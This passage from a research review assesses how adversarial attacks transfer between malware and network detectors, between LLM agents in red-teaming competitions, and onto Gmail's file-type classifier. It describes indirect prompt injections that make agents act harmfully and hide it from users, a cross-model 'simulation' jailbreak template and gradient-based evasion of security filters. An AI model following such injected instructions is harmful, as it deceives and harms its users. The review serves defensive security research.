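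FGSM's best success rate was 52.9%, against 45.2% for PGD, and FGSM did better at all eight limits on the size of the change. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD's extra steps made it overfit to the surrogate. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with one image classifier. However, several details of the malware experiment make both its success rates and the overfitting explanation less reliable.

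The two headline rates come from different limits on how much each feature could change. PGD reached 45.2% with a limit of 0.20 standard deviations, while FGSM reached 52.9% with a limit of 0.15. At 0.15, PGD reached 43.7%.

"Success" here means any error on the 1,195 test files, about half of which are harmless. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the files before any attack, so at the 0.15 limit FGSM added about 41 percentage points and PGD about 32. The share of malware missed is a more relevant measure, because making a harmless program look malicious doesn't help someone hide malware. The forest missed 10.7% of the malware before the attacks. At the same limit, it missed 52.5% after FGSM and 43.6% after PGD.

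The total size of PGD's changes to the files was also 21% smaller on average, because its steps did not push every feature to the limit. Part of FGSM's advantage could come from making larger changes. PGD at a limit of 0.10 changed the features by about the same total amount as FGSM at 0.075, and the two attacks scored 36.2% and 38.9%. The total changes were also about equal for PGD at 0.20 and FGSM at 0.15, which scored 45.2% and 52.9%. The difference in size therefore explains some of the gap at the lower limit but much less at the higher one.

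The evidence for overfitting is much weaker. If PGD had overfitted, it should have fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did while fooling the forest less often. Alevcan and colleagues do not list the success rates on the surrogate, but anyone can recover them from the transfer score, which they define as

transfer score = success rate on target / success rate on surrogate

Dividing the target rate by the transfer score gives a success rate on the surrogate of 0.66 for both FGSM and PGD at every limit. At a limit of 0.15, the calculations are 0.529/0.802 for FGSM and 0.437/0.663 for PGD. At 0.01, the smallest limit, they are 0.189/0.287 and 0.160/0.242. These figures show no sign that PGD fitted the surrogate better, and they conflict with the paper's statement that success on the surrogate rose with the size of the change. The most likely explanation is that the transfer scores were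 calculated by dividing every target rate by one fixed number. If so, the transfer score is just the target rate on another scale, and FGSM's 19% higher average score is no additional evidence.

The experiment also didn't produce any altered files. Several of the 30 features are yes-or-no flags, such as whether the file has a digital signature, which can't change by 0.15 standard deviations in a real file. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results an upper bound. But a small limit on each feature also excludes attacks that are possible in practice. Malware doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, so a real attacker can add large amounts of harmless content, as the attack systems for Windows files often do. The rate for real files could therefore be higher or lower than the one measured in feature space.

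### Transfer between network intrusion detectors

An attacker who alters network traffic controls only part of what the detector measures. They can delay or enlarge their own packets but have less influence over the victim's replies, which many flow records also count. The network studies described here avoid this limit by altering the flow records directly.

Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, tested five image attacks on two convolutional networks. They used three datasets: traffic from household devices infected by botnets, domain names generated by malware, and measurements from the RIPE Atlas internet monitoring network. The altered examples usually did not transfer, but when they did, their success rate on the target ranged from 63% to 100%. They transferred well mainly when the two networks were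 trained on the same dataset and differed only in design, but an outside attacker would seldom have that dataset.

Newer studies report much more widespread transfer. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to create altered records, then tested them on a random forest. The forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered records from a dataset of traffic between household and office devices. Its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points after FGSM changes of at most 0.01 on a standardised scale.

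Oddly, the same attack barely affected the source model, which was still 95.5% accurate. The forest's collapse therefore can't be due mainly to a weakness that both models share. Demontis and colleagues' explanation of why forests misclassify digits fits better. They argue that small changes to every feature cross thresholds in many trees, whether or not those changes fool the source model.

The 73-point drop also overstates the danger. The detector sorted traffic into 12 classes, so mistaking one kind of scan for another counted as an error even though it would still raise an alarm. The 30 features included each connection's identifier, timestamp and protocol code. A small numerical change to an identifier or protocol code has no meaning on a real network, and a forest that had learned to rely on such features would be fragile regardless of an attacker's skill.

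### Eight attacks on fifteen detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports the broadest of these comparisons. Alatawi used 6.3 million flow records from NF-UQ-NIDS, a dataset that combines several collections of ordinary and malicious traffic. She used eight attacks to alter malicious records so that they would fool a neural network, then tested the altered records on that network and 14 other detectors. An attack succeeded if the detector classified the altered record as normal.

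Alatawi reports how many malicious records each detector caught in a mixture of 230,879 ordinary attacks and 205,224 altered ones. Subtracting the ordinary attacks gives an estimate for the altered ones alone. The estimates in the table are accurate to about two percentage points.

| Detector | Type | Ordinary attacks missed | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (source) | Neural network | 8% | 82% |
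| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 9% | 32% |
| Random forest | Many independent trees | 3% | 71% |
| Extra trees | Many independent trees | 3% | 65% |
| Decision tree | Single tree | 3% | 63% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 3% | 63% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 3% | 52% |
| AdaBoost | Boosted trees | 7% | 45% |
| Gradient boosting | Boosted trees | 6% | 44% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 2% | 25% |
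| Logistic regression | Linear | 22% | 45% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Linear | 18% | 37% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Linear | 57% | 72% |
| Naive Bayes | Probabilistic | 46% | 59% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | Probabilistic | 3% | 80% |

The type of detector is a poor predictor of how well attacks transfer. Detectors that use boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each tree corrects the errors of the last, missed between 25% and 63% of the altered attacks. The multilayer perceptron resembles the source network more than any tree does, yet it missed fewer altered attacks than every tree-based detector except LightGBM. Accuracy on ordinary traffic was no better as a predictor. The random forest and LightGBM were both excellent before the attack, but the random forest missed more of the altered attacks.

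Some of the high rates have little to do with the alterations. Linear discriminant analysis missed 57% of attacks before they were altered, so the alterations added only about 15 percentage points. Quadratic discriminant analysis caught nearly all unaltered attacks, but it raised false alarms on about 65% of normal connections, which would make it useless in practice.

The choice of attack mattered as much as the detector. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary, each had a median success rate between 82% and 88% across the detectors. JSMA, which changes only a few influential features, was one of the two weakest. In 2021, however, Nowroozi and colleagues found transfer for three attacks, which included JSMA but not PGD or DeepFool. The datasets, models and settings all differed, so neither ranking can be relied on for other detectors.

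### A defence against familiar attacks

Alatawi's proposed defence combines many LightGBM models, trained on both ordinary and altered records, to classify each record as normal, attack or "adversarial" (an attack that someone has altered). According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 0.41 to 0.03. But the starting average is 0.56 in the results section, and the estimates in the table also average 0.56. The 0.41 appears to be a mistake, and correcting it makes the improvement larger.

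Either starting figure overstates the improvement, because it averages fifteen detectors, including the source network and several weak ones. The defence uses LightGBM, which was already the hardest to fool. Compared with a single LightGBM model without adversarial training, the defence still cut the attack success rate substantially, from about 25% to 3%. Combining detectors was not enough on its own, since ensembles without adversarial training still let through 52% to 60% of the altered attacks.

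The remaining 3% came from one attack, ZOO, which estimates gradients by repeatedly querying a model. ZOO succeeded 27% of the time, and the other seven attacks never succeeded. However, the defence had trained on 820,903 records altered by the same eight attacks on the same source network. A second model identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight had altered a record, so each attack seems to leave a recognisable pattern in the numbers. The defence may have learned those patterns without becoming much better at recognising malicious traffic altered in a new way.

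No attacker in this test knew about the defence or tried to get around it. An attacker with the same knowledge could train a new surrogate to imitate the defended detector and attack that surrogate instead. Alatawi limits her claim to the attacks she tested and leaves unseen ones for future work.

McFadden and colleagues ran a tougher test on their Android detectors. They trained each detector over 15 rounds, with a new attack in every round, and then let attackers with full access try to evade it. Their own attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a different one 16.3%. They repeated the training with only half of the available code fragments. An attacker who used the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. If network detectors behave similarly, a 3% success rate for familiar attacks is a poor guide to the rate for unfamiliar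 ones.

### What researchers had to rebuild

Image attacks need almost no adaptation once a file or connection is represented as a list of numbers. Nowroozi et al. and Alatawi used existing libraries of standard attacks, and Alevcan et al. used the usual formulas for FGSM and PGD. The use of surrogates also carried over directly from image attacks.

Attacks on working programs needed a new search method. Song et al. and McFadden et al. replaced the gradient step with a choice among modifications that should preserve behaviour, and replaced the usual limit on the size of the change with the requirement that the program still work. This is method transfer only in a loose sense, because these attacks share little with the image attacks beyond the goal of finding a change that causes a misclassification.

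None of the three network studies rebuilt the attack in this way. Raj and colleagues state that they tested changes to features and did not show that an attacker could produce the corresponding traffic, and Alatawi states the same. FENCE comes closer because it keeps related traffic features consistent with one another. Raj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evasion remained possible under realistic constraints, so the lack of real traffic in these experiments is not evidence that network detectors are safe.

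The evidence from malware is therefore stronger than the evidence from networks, and it shows less transfer to commercial products than one might expect from the feature-space rates. In the clearest results with actual files, which date from 2020, attacks transferred more than 80% of the time between two research detectors but less than 7% of the time between those detectors and commercial antivirus. Košťál and Jureček also found poor transfer in 2026.

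How well random forests resist attacks can depend heavily on the space in which the attacks are made. Forests were among the worst performers when Alatawi and Raj and colleagues altered flow records, and the forest in the EMBER2018 experiment also failed often. All these experiments included attacks that could slightly change every feature at once, which someone editing a real program or connection usually cannot do. Forests held up much better when Demontis and colleagues' attack could add only a few features to Android malware. However, McFadden and colleagues' strategy still evaded them 93.3% of the time, using a surrogate of the same type and up to 20 submissions per app.

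## Public attack competitions

In a public attack competition, organisers put several AI models online and let anyone try to break them for prizes. Participants write their own attacks, see how the model responds and try again. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that competitions give a better idea of how well defences will work, because real attackers also tailor their attacks to the target.

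After the competition, the organisers replay a sample of the successful attacks unchanged on the other models and count how many work again. This measures input transfer for attacks written by people rather than by programs such as GCG. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted the two largest studies of this kind, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Both tested agents in simulated settings.

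### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent tools and rules, and gave the attacker a goal that would break those rules, such as obtaining another patient's medical records. AI judges made the initial decisions, and government experts could review appeals.

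Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The paper's average success rate is 12.7%, apparently because its denominator is user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, instructions hidden in data that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

For the replays, the researchers kept up to five attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. They report three findings about transfer:

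- Attacks that had beaten robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best.
- Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did.
- The least robust models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks made on most other models.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Two models from the same developer, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable, but one was much easier to attack than the other.

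### The March 2026 results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition held in late 2025 with a narrower task. Participants could only place instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file, and could not talk to the agent itself. A successful attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

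Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the final answer. Most of the 41 scenarios used both tests. The scenarios covered agents that call software tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8).

The competition had 464 participants and a prize pool of $40,000. Participants made 271,588 attempts and chose 67,634 of them to submit for judging. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submitted attempts and 3.2% of all attempts, counting the unsubmitted ones as failures.

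Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest rate, at 1.0%. In the main rounds, participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably more robust, as the correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

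### How to read the transfer table

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, with at most nine from each pair of model and scenario. They used the original 13 models and two others, though models that cannot read images skipped the screen-based scenarios. The results form a table with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Each cell contains

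transfer rate from A to B = (A's attacks that succeed on B) / (A's attacks replayed on B)

Here is part of three rows, with ranges where the paper's text groups several targets together.

| Source model | Attacks in the sample | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on more vulnerable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
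| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 25–64% |

Each row shows how well attacks from one source transfer, and each column how well one target resists them. Attacks made on Opus succeeded against every other model, including Qwen, at least 44% of the time. Attacks made on Qwen succeeded against Opus 0% of the time after rounding (at most one of the 276) and against Sonnet 1% of the time. Attacks made on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 fell in between, succeeding against Opus 1% to 5% of the time and against every other target more than 10% of the time.

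Attacks did not always work again on their source model, the one they were made on, because a model can respond differently to the same input. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is therefore high, since many of these attacks would fail on a second try even against their source model.

Overall, 53% of the attacks worked against Qwen and 2.5% against Opus. The Opus figure includes 44 attacks that had already worked against Opus, at least half of which worked again. Without those 44, fewer than 2% of the attacks worked against Opus.

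The rates in the Opus row are somewhat uncertain because they are based on only 44 attacks, so a single attack changes a rate by more than two percentage points. Dziemian and colleagues also ran each attack only once per target.

### Why transfer runs mostly one way

In both competitions, attacks transferred well from robust models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness.

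Selection is a simpler explanation for the one-way pattern. Only strong attacks beat a robust model, so they tend to work on vulnerable models too. The attacks that beat a vulnerable model include many weak ones, which fail against better-defended models. This would produce the pattern even if the models differed only in their general level of resistance.

The choice of scenarios probably exaggerates the pattern in the 2026 results. The attacks on Opus come mostly from the 13 scenarios where someone beat it, which may be easier to attack on any model. The attacks on Gemini come from all the scenarios, including many where nobody beat Opus. Some of them may therefore have failed against Opus because the scenario was difficult, rather than because the attack was weak.

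The 2025 competition largely avoids this problem. The researchers had 4,700 attacks, 97% of the 4,840 needed for five attacks per model in each scenario, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. Every source model therefore contributed attacks from nearly every scenario, and attacks on robust models still transferred best. Ball and colleagues found a similar imbalance between two models with automated suffixes.

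Whether an attack transfers to Opus seems to depend more on the robustness of the model it was developed on than on whether the two models share a developer. Attacks developed on Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model that succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. Attacks developed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from the same family but slightly less robust, did not exceed that rate.

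This makes a weak open model a poor surrogate for developing attacks on a strong commercial one. Attacks developed on Qwen succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time, close to the rate Hofer and colleagues found for automated injections developed on a much smaller Qwen model. Attacks developed on a robust model transfer better, but they take many attempts to find. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts for each success against Opus.

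The organisers used the same pattern to decide what to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model and withheld the rest from the public. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since an attack that failed in one replay could still succeed in another.

### Templates that work on many models

Some attacks needed only small changes to work in a new scenario or on a new model. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their wording. Together, the 63 attacks in the largest group succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All of them told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls.

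One participant wrote all 63. Three of the four smaller groups also came from one person each, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity. The results therefore show what a small number of skilled people found, and a different group might have found other weaknesses.

Zou, Lin and colleagues found similar templates in 2025. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which AI agents attacked other agents. Many of the competition's 1,433 winning attacks took the same form across unrelated applications.

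### Selection, prizes and inside knowledge

These studies are good evidence that attacks written by people can transfer between commercial models of the time. They don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the organisers replayed only attacks that had already worked. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to 45% of the replayed attacks but only 8.5% of the original attempts.

The source model is also less certain than in a laboratory experiment. A participant could develop an attack on one model, adapt it for a second and submit it against both. The organisers removed duplicates only within the same pair of model and scenario, so identical text could enter the sample under several source models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that adapting attacks from one model to another may inflate the transfer rates.

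Prizes may add to the effect. The 2025 competition awarded some of them for the total number of successes, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to try it on every other model. In the later competition, the organisers varied the order of the models and hid their names to spread people's effort more evenly. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate.

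Participants in the later competition also knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off additional filters. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That is reasonable given how much participants knew, but a more skilled attacker could do better than the average participant. Successful attacks against every model also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

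### Later rounds

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 contains the most detailed later results. They are based on 1,130 attacks from the first quarter's round, which had 28 new scenarios. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 2.0% on Opus 5, 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna.

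These figures show that attacks from the competition still worked on some newer models, and that models still differed widely in robustness. They can't confirm the one-way pattern, because neither company's report breaks down the results by source model. They also can't show how often attacks transfer in general, because the test used only attacks that had already transferred well.

The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This should favour the other companies. However, the organisers of the earlier competition gave participating developers the attacks that had succeeded against their models, so the developers may have trained newer models against similar attacks.

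Replayed attacks also become less useful as tests when models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the attacks from 2025 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. An attacker who adapts can still succeed much more often than results on a fixed set of attacks suggest. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.5% of single replayed attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% of attempts by Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier models. The two tests used different scenarios, and Shade had practised on the scenarios in its test, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much adapting helps.

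In November 2026, Reflection AI was co-sponsoring a three-week public competition on prompt injection against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.

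## Tests of production systems and reports of real attacks

An attacker targeting a commercial product has to get past the additional filters that Gray Swan's competition left out, and the resulting file or message still has to work as intended. Few published tests cover both requirements. The most detailed one concerns Gmail, and it is also the clearest case of method transfer from text to files.

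### Misleading Gmail's file router

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail scans attachments for malware. Thorough scanning is slow, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the programs that identify the type is Magika, Google's open-source neural network. If an attacker gets Magika to mistake a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner not designed for PDFs, and the attacker avoids the harder task of fooling the right scanner.

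The researchers, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked Magika with GCG, the method for finding jailbreak suffixes. A byte has 256 possible values, so GCG can treat a file as text with a vocabulary of 256 tokens. Their main change to GCG was to replace bytes already in the file instead of adding a suffix. Two of them, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had helped invent GCG, so the study doesn't show how easily other people could adapt it.

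Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Attacks that ignored whether the altered files would still open misled it on 90% of 1,130 test files, ten from each of 113 types, by changing five bytes. A second test covered seven common formats and changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as those in comments. Under this restriction, changing 13 bytes succeeded 90% of the time, and every attack succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

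This attacker therefore needed only a few extra bytes to keep the files working. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file.

The 90% is the share of files that Magika mislabelled, not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver. Gmail has other checks, and a wrong label helps the attacker only if it sends the file to an unsuitable scanner. With Gmail's permission, the team tested the whole system on a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had not detected. They also had to get around an older kind of file-type detector and rules based on file names. Gmail delivered the file to a second account the team controlled. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have had to help open it. The test shows that the attack could work from end to end, but the team tested only one file, so the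 result doesn't give a success rate.

### From a public model to a secret one

The attack on Gmail did not depend on input transfer, although the paper's full title refers to "transferable adversarial attacks". The production version of Magika had the same parameters as the public one, so anyone who downloaded the public model had a copy of the target, which made the attack white-box. Input transfer mattered only when the team asked what would happen if Google kept the production model secret.

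In these tests, the attacker knew Magika's design and training code and could collect similar training data, but had to train surrogate models. The simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a different random start and keep the result private. With ten bytes changed, files altered to fool one surrogate fooled the private model 35% of the time, whereas a direct attack fooled the public model on nearly all files. But an attacker who trained more surrogates and attacked them all at once did almost as well as with a direct attack.

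Nasr and colleagues then tried four other known defences.

| Defence | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the private model a different design | Attacks from a single surrogate transfer less often | Surrogates with varied designs improve transfer again |
| Read different parts of the file | Attacks from a single surrogate transfer much less often | Success exceeds 90% with enough surrogates (the team trained up to 4,096) |
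| Adversarial training | The model resists changes up to the size used in training | Larger changes nearly always succeed, and accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when training covers 10 bytes and below 90% for 15 |
| Similarity unpairing | Attacks from the public model transfer less often | The attacker can train more models in the same way |

Similarity unpairing applies the theory of gradient alignment by training the public model to stay accurate while reducing R, the alignment between its gradients and the private model's.

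Google adopted a defence that uses one round of the AES cipher to scramble each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before the network reads it. Changing one byte of the file then changes several of the bytes that the network receives, in a way that the attacker cannot predict without the key. The full cipher uses many rounds and would hide the patterns that the network needs, but after one round the network can still learn to tell file types apart. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

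Comparing this 20% with the original 90% exaggerates the effect of the scrambling, because only the attacker in the original test had the target model. The improvement is still large when the comparison is with the secret retrained model, which attacks using many surrogates together could fool almost as often as a direct attack. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining errors are not due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random can also mislead the model.

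One round of the defence adds less than a microsecond per file and, according to the team, does not heavily affect accuracy, though further rounds reduce it significantly. The defence does not protect against someone who obtains the key or can send the system a very large number of test files. The team also doubts that it will suit every task. File types differ so much that a network can recognise them after some scrambling, but subtler patterns might not survive.

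Google has deployed the one-round version in Gmail, and the team reports that its attacks no longer work there. It released the defence code but withheld the attack code.

Nasr and colleagues accept that publishing Magika made it easier to attack, but argue that publishing it also let researchers find and fix the weakness. They conclude that a company with a defence like theirs can publish a version of its model without giving attackers any advantage. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the same team designed both the defence and the attacks on it.

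### Earlier tests of security products

Researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus product without a surrogate, because Cylance's own model came with the software. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they took the product apart and found that its model was strongly biased towards one video game. Cylance had apparently made an exception for the game to avoid false alarms. When the researchers added harmless text from the game to malicious programs, the product usually rated them as safe. This worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

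The researchers wrote that they were not AI experts, and they did not compute gradients. The same addition worked on many files, but the researchers tested it against only one product, so the case is not evidence of input transfer.

According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests, compared with the roughly 85% that others had reported. Loeb (2019) points out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight Cyber had not warned the company before publishing. Cylance released a patch three days later that checked for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the most easily manipulated features. It called the problem fully fixed, but in September Skylight reported that the bypass still worked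 on the home edition.

The CERT Coordination Center also expected attackers to find other ways to manipulate the model, because similar neural networks had failed in face recognition and self-driving cars. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would hinder attackers. Song and colleagues' experiments a year later supported this prediction of method transfer.

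The attack on Proofpoint's email filter used a surrogate, a copy of the filter's scoring model. The filter wrote its spam scores into email headers, and two security researchers, Pearce and Landers, collected these scores and trained the copy on them. They released code from this work as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). According to *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID, they used what they learned from the copy to write emails that the live system scored favourably. They therefore transferred what they had learned about the model's scoring, much as McFadden and colleagues reused an attack strategy instead of finished apps. The entry gives no success rate.

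Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how serious this was, rating the severity as low. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one, that the engine detected only spam, not malware, and that most customers also used a newer engine that updated itself for each recipient. Someone could therefore copy the model and still gain little against the full product. The company advised customers to block messages to invalid addresses, because the automatic replies could reveal the scores, and told them how to remove the scores from headers.

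Two further cases come from Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose researchers tested detectors of the kind it sells. The first detector looked for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware on an infected computer and the person directing it. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a copy of a MITRE ATLAS record, describes a surrogate trained on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious web request headers. The surrogate detected about 99% of malicious traffic. After the team altered some malicious headers, the detector classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence, which is a measure of the model's certainty and not of how often the attack worked. It is unclear from the record whether the final test was on the production model or the surrogate.

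The second detector looked for domain names that malware generates automatically to reach its controllers. According to PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*, the team evaded a convolutional network with a general method of altering names that can evade "most ML-based DGA detection modules". An attacker would not need a surrogate if one method worked on most detectors, but the record gives no results for individual detectors to support that claim. Neither record describes the company changing its products afterwards.

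### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals mostly use simpler methods, and that this is why security teams have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

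Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, its results were inconclusive for about 9,000 phishing pages, which people then had to review. Most of these pages differed from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been common for decades.

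*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses 100 of these pages as adversarial examples and treats them as evidence that criminals are adopting adversarial techniques, while noting that such techniques may differ from those used on images. It also describes all 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector, although the original finding was only that the detector was uncertain about them. People can interpret the pages differently partly because definitions vary on whether an adversarial example must come from an algorithm such as FGSM or can be any input altered on purpose, such as a logo distorted by a phisher.

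An attacker has to get past all four layers of Facebook's spam filter, some of which do not use machine learning. The filter also does not respond immediately, so the attacker may never learn which change helped. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, however, and the winners were the last. Many papers measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend.

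Apruzzese and colleagues found that research rarely considers such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients. They argue that gradients are rare because they are seldom the easiest way to attack, and that Gmail was an exception. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, while misleading Gmail's router took a few bytes and a standard method. This is a good argument that a rational attacker might sometimes compute gradients, but it is not evidence that any criminal has. The attack was also unusually easy because Google had published the exact model.

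The study also considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best ones, and it assumes this attacker otherwise follows the same strategy as GCG. It gives no separate success rate, so it does not show how much the gradients helped.

For network intrusion detection, the conclusion from 2022 still has support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It adds that outsiders normally cannot see or query the model, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of it are more practical.

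### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent reports describe more attacks by people with real motives, though mostly on language models. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI malware-analysis tools. The injection failed on the models Check Point tested, and the program looked like an unfinished experiment. The injection was an instruction in plain English, so writing it required no gradients or surrogate model.

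Google searched an archive of public web pages for known forms of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the number of injections Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did a similar study, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

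An attacker who puts an instruction on a public page often cannot know which model will read it, so the attack isn't of much use unless it transfers. But these scans only count attempts, so they cannot show how often a model followed the instruction. They also searched for known patterns, so they would tend to miss the nonsensical strings that GCG produces.

VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The report documents 22 techniques for building indirect prompt injections, and what Unit 42 describes as the first observed use of one in an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

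Attackers also still evade traditional detectors by simple means. Unit 42 traced 444,898 newly registered domains to a single actor. These domains redirected visitors to 178 others whose names were misspelled words run together, apparently to defeat detectors that look for dictionary words. These incidents fit Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, since the attackers wrote sentences or misspelled words instead of optimising anything.

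### Who reports attacks

Few cases are available to learn from. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counted 26 attack scenarios in MITRE ATLAS from 2016 to 2024. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 more results, but a report can mention an attack even if nobody attacked a model.

Researchers staged many of the published cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world examples, mostly from ATLAS. Some came from academics who attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal even if the model had made the intended mistake.

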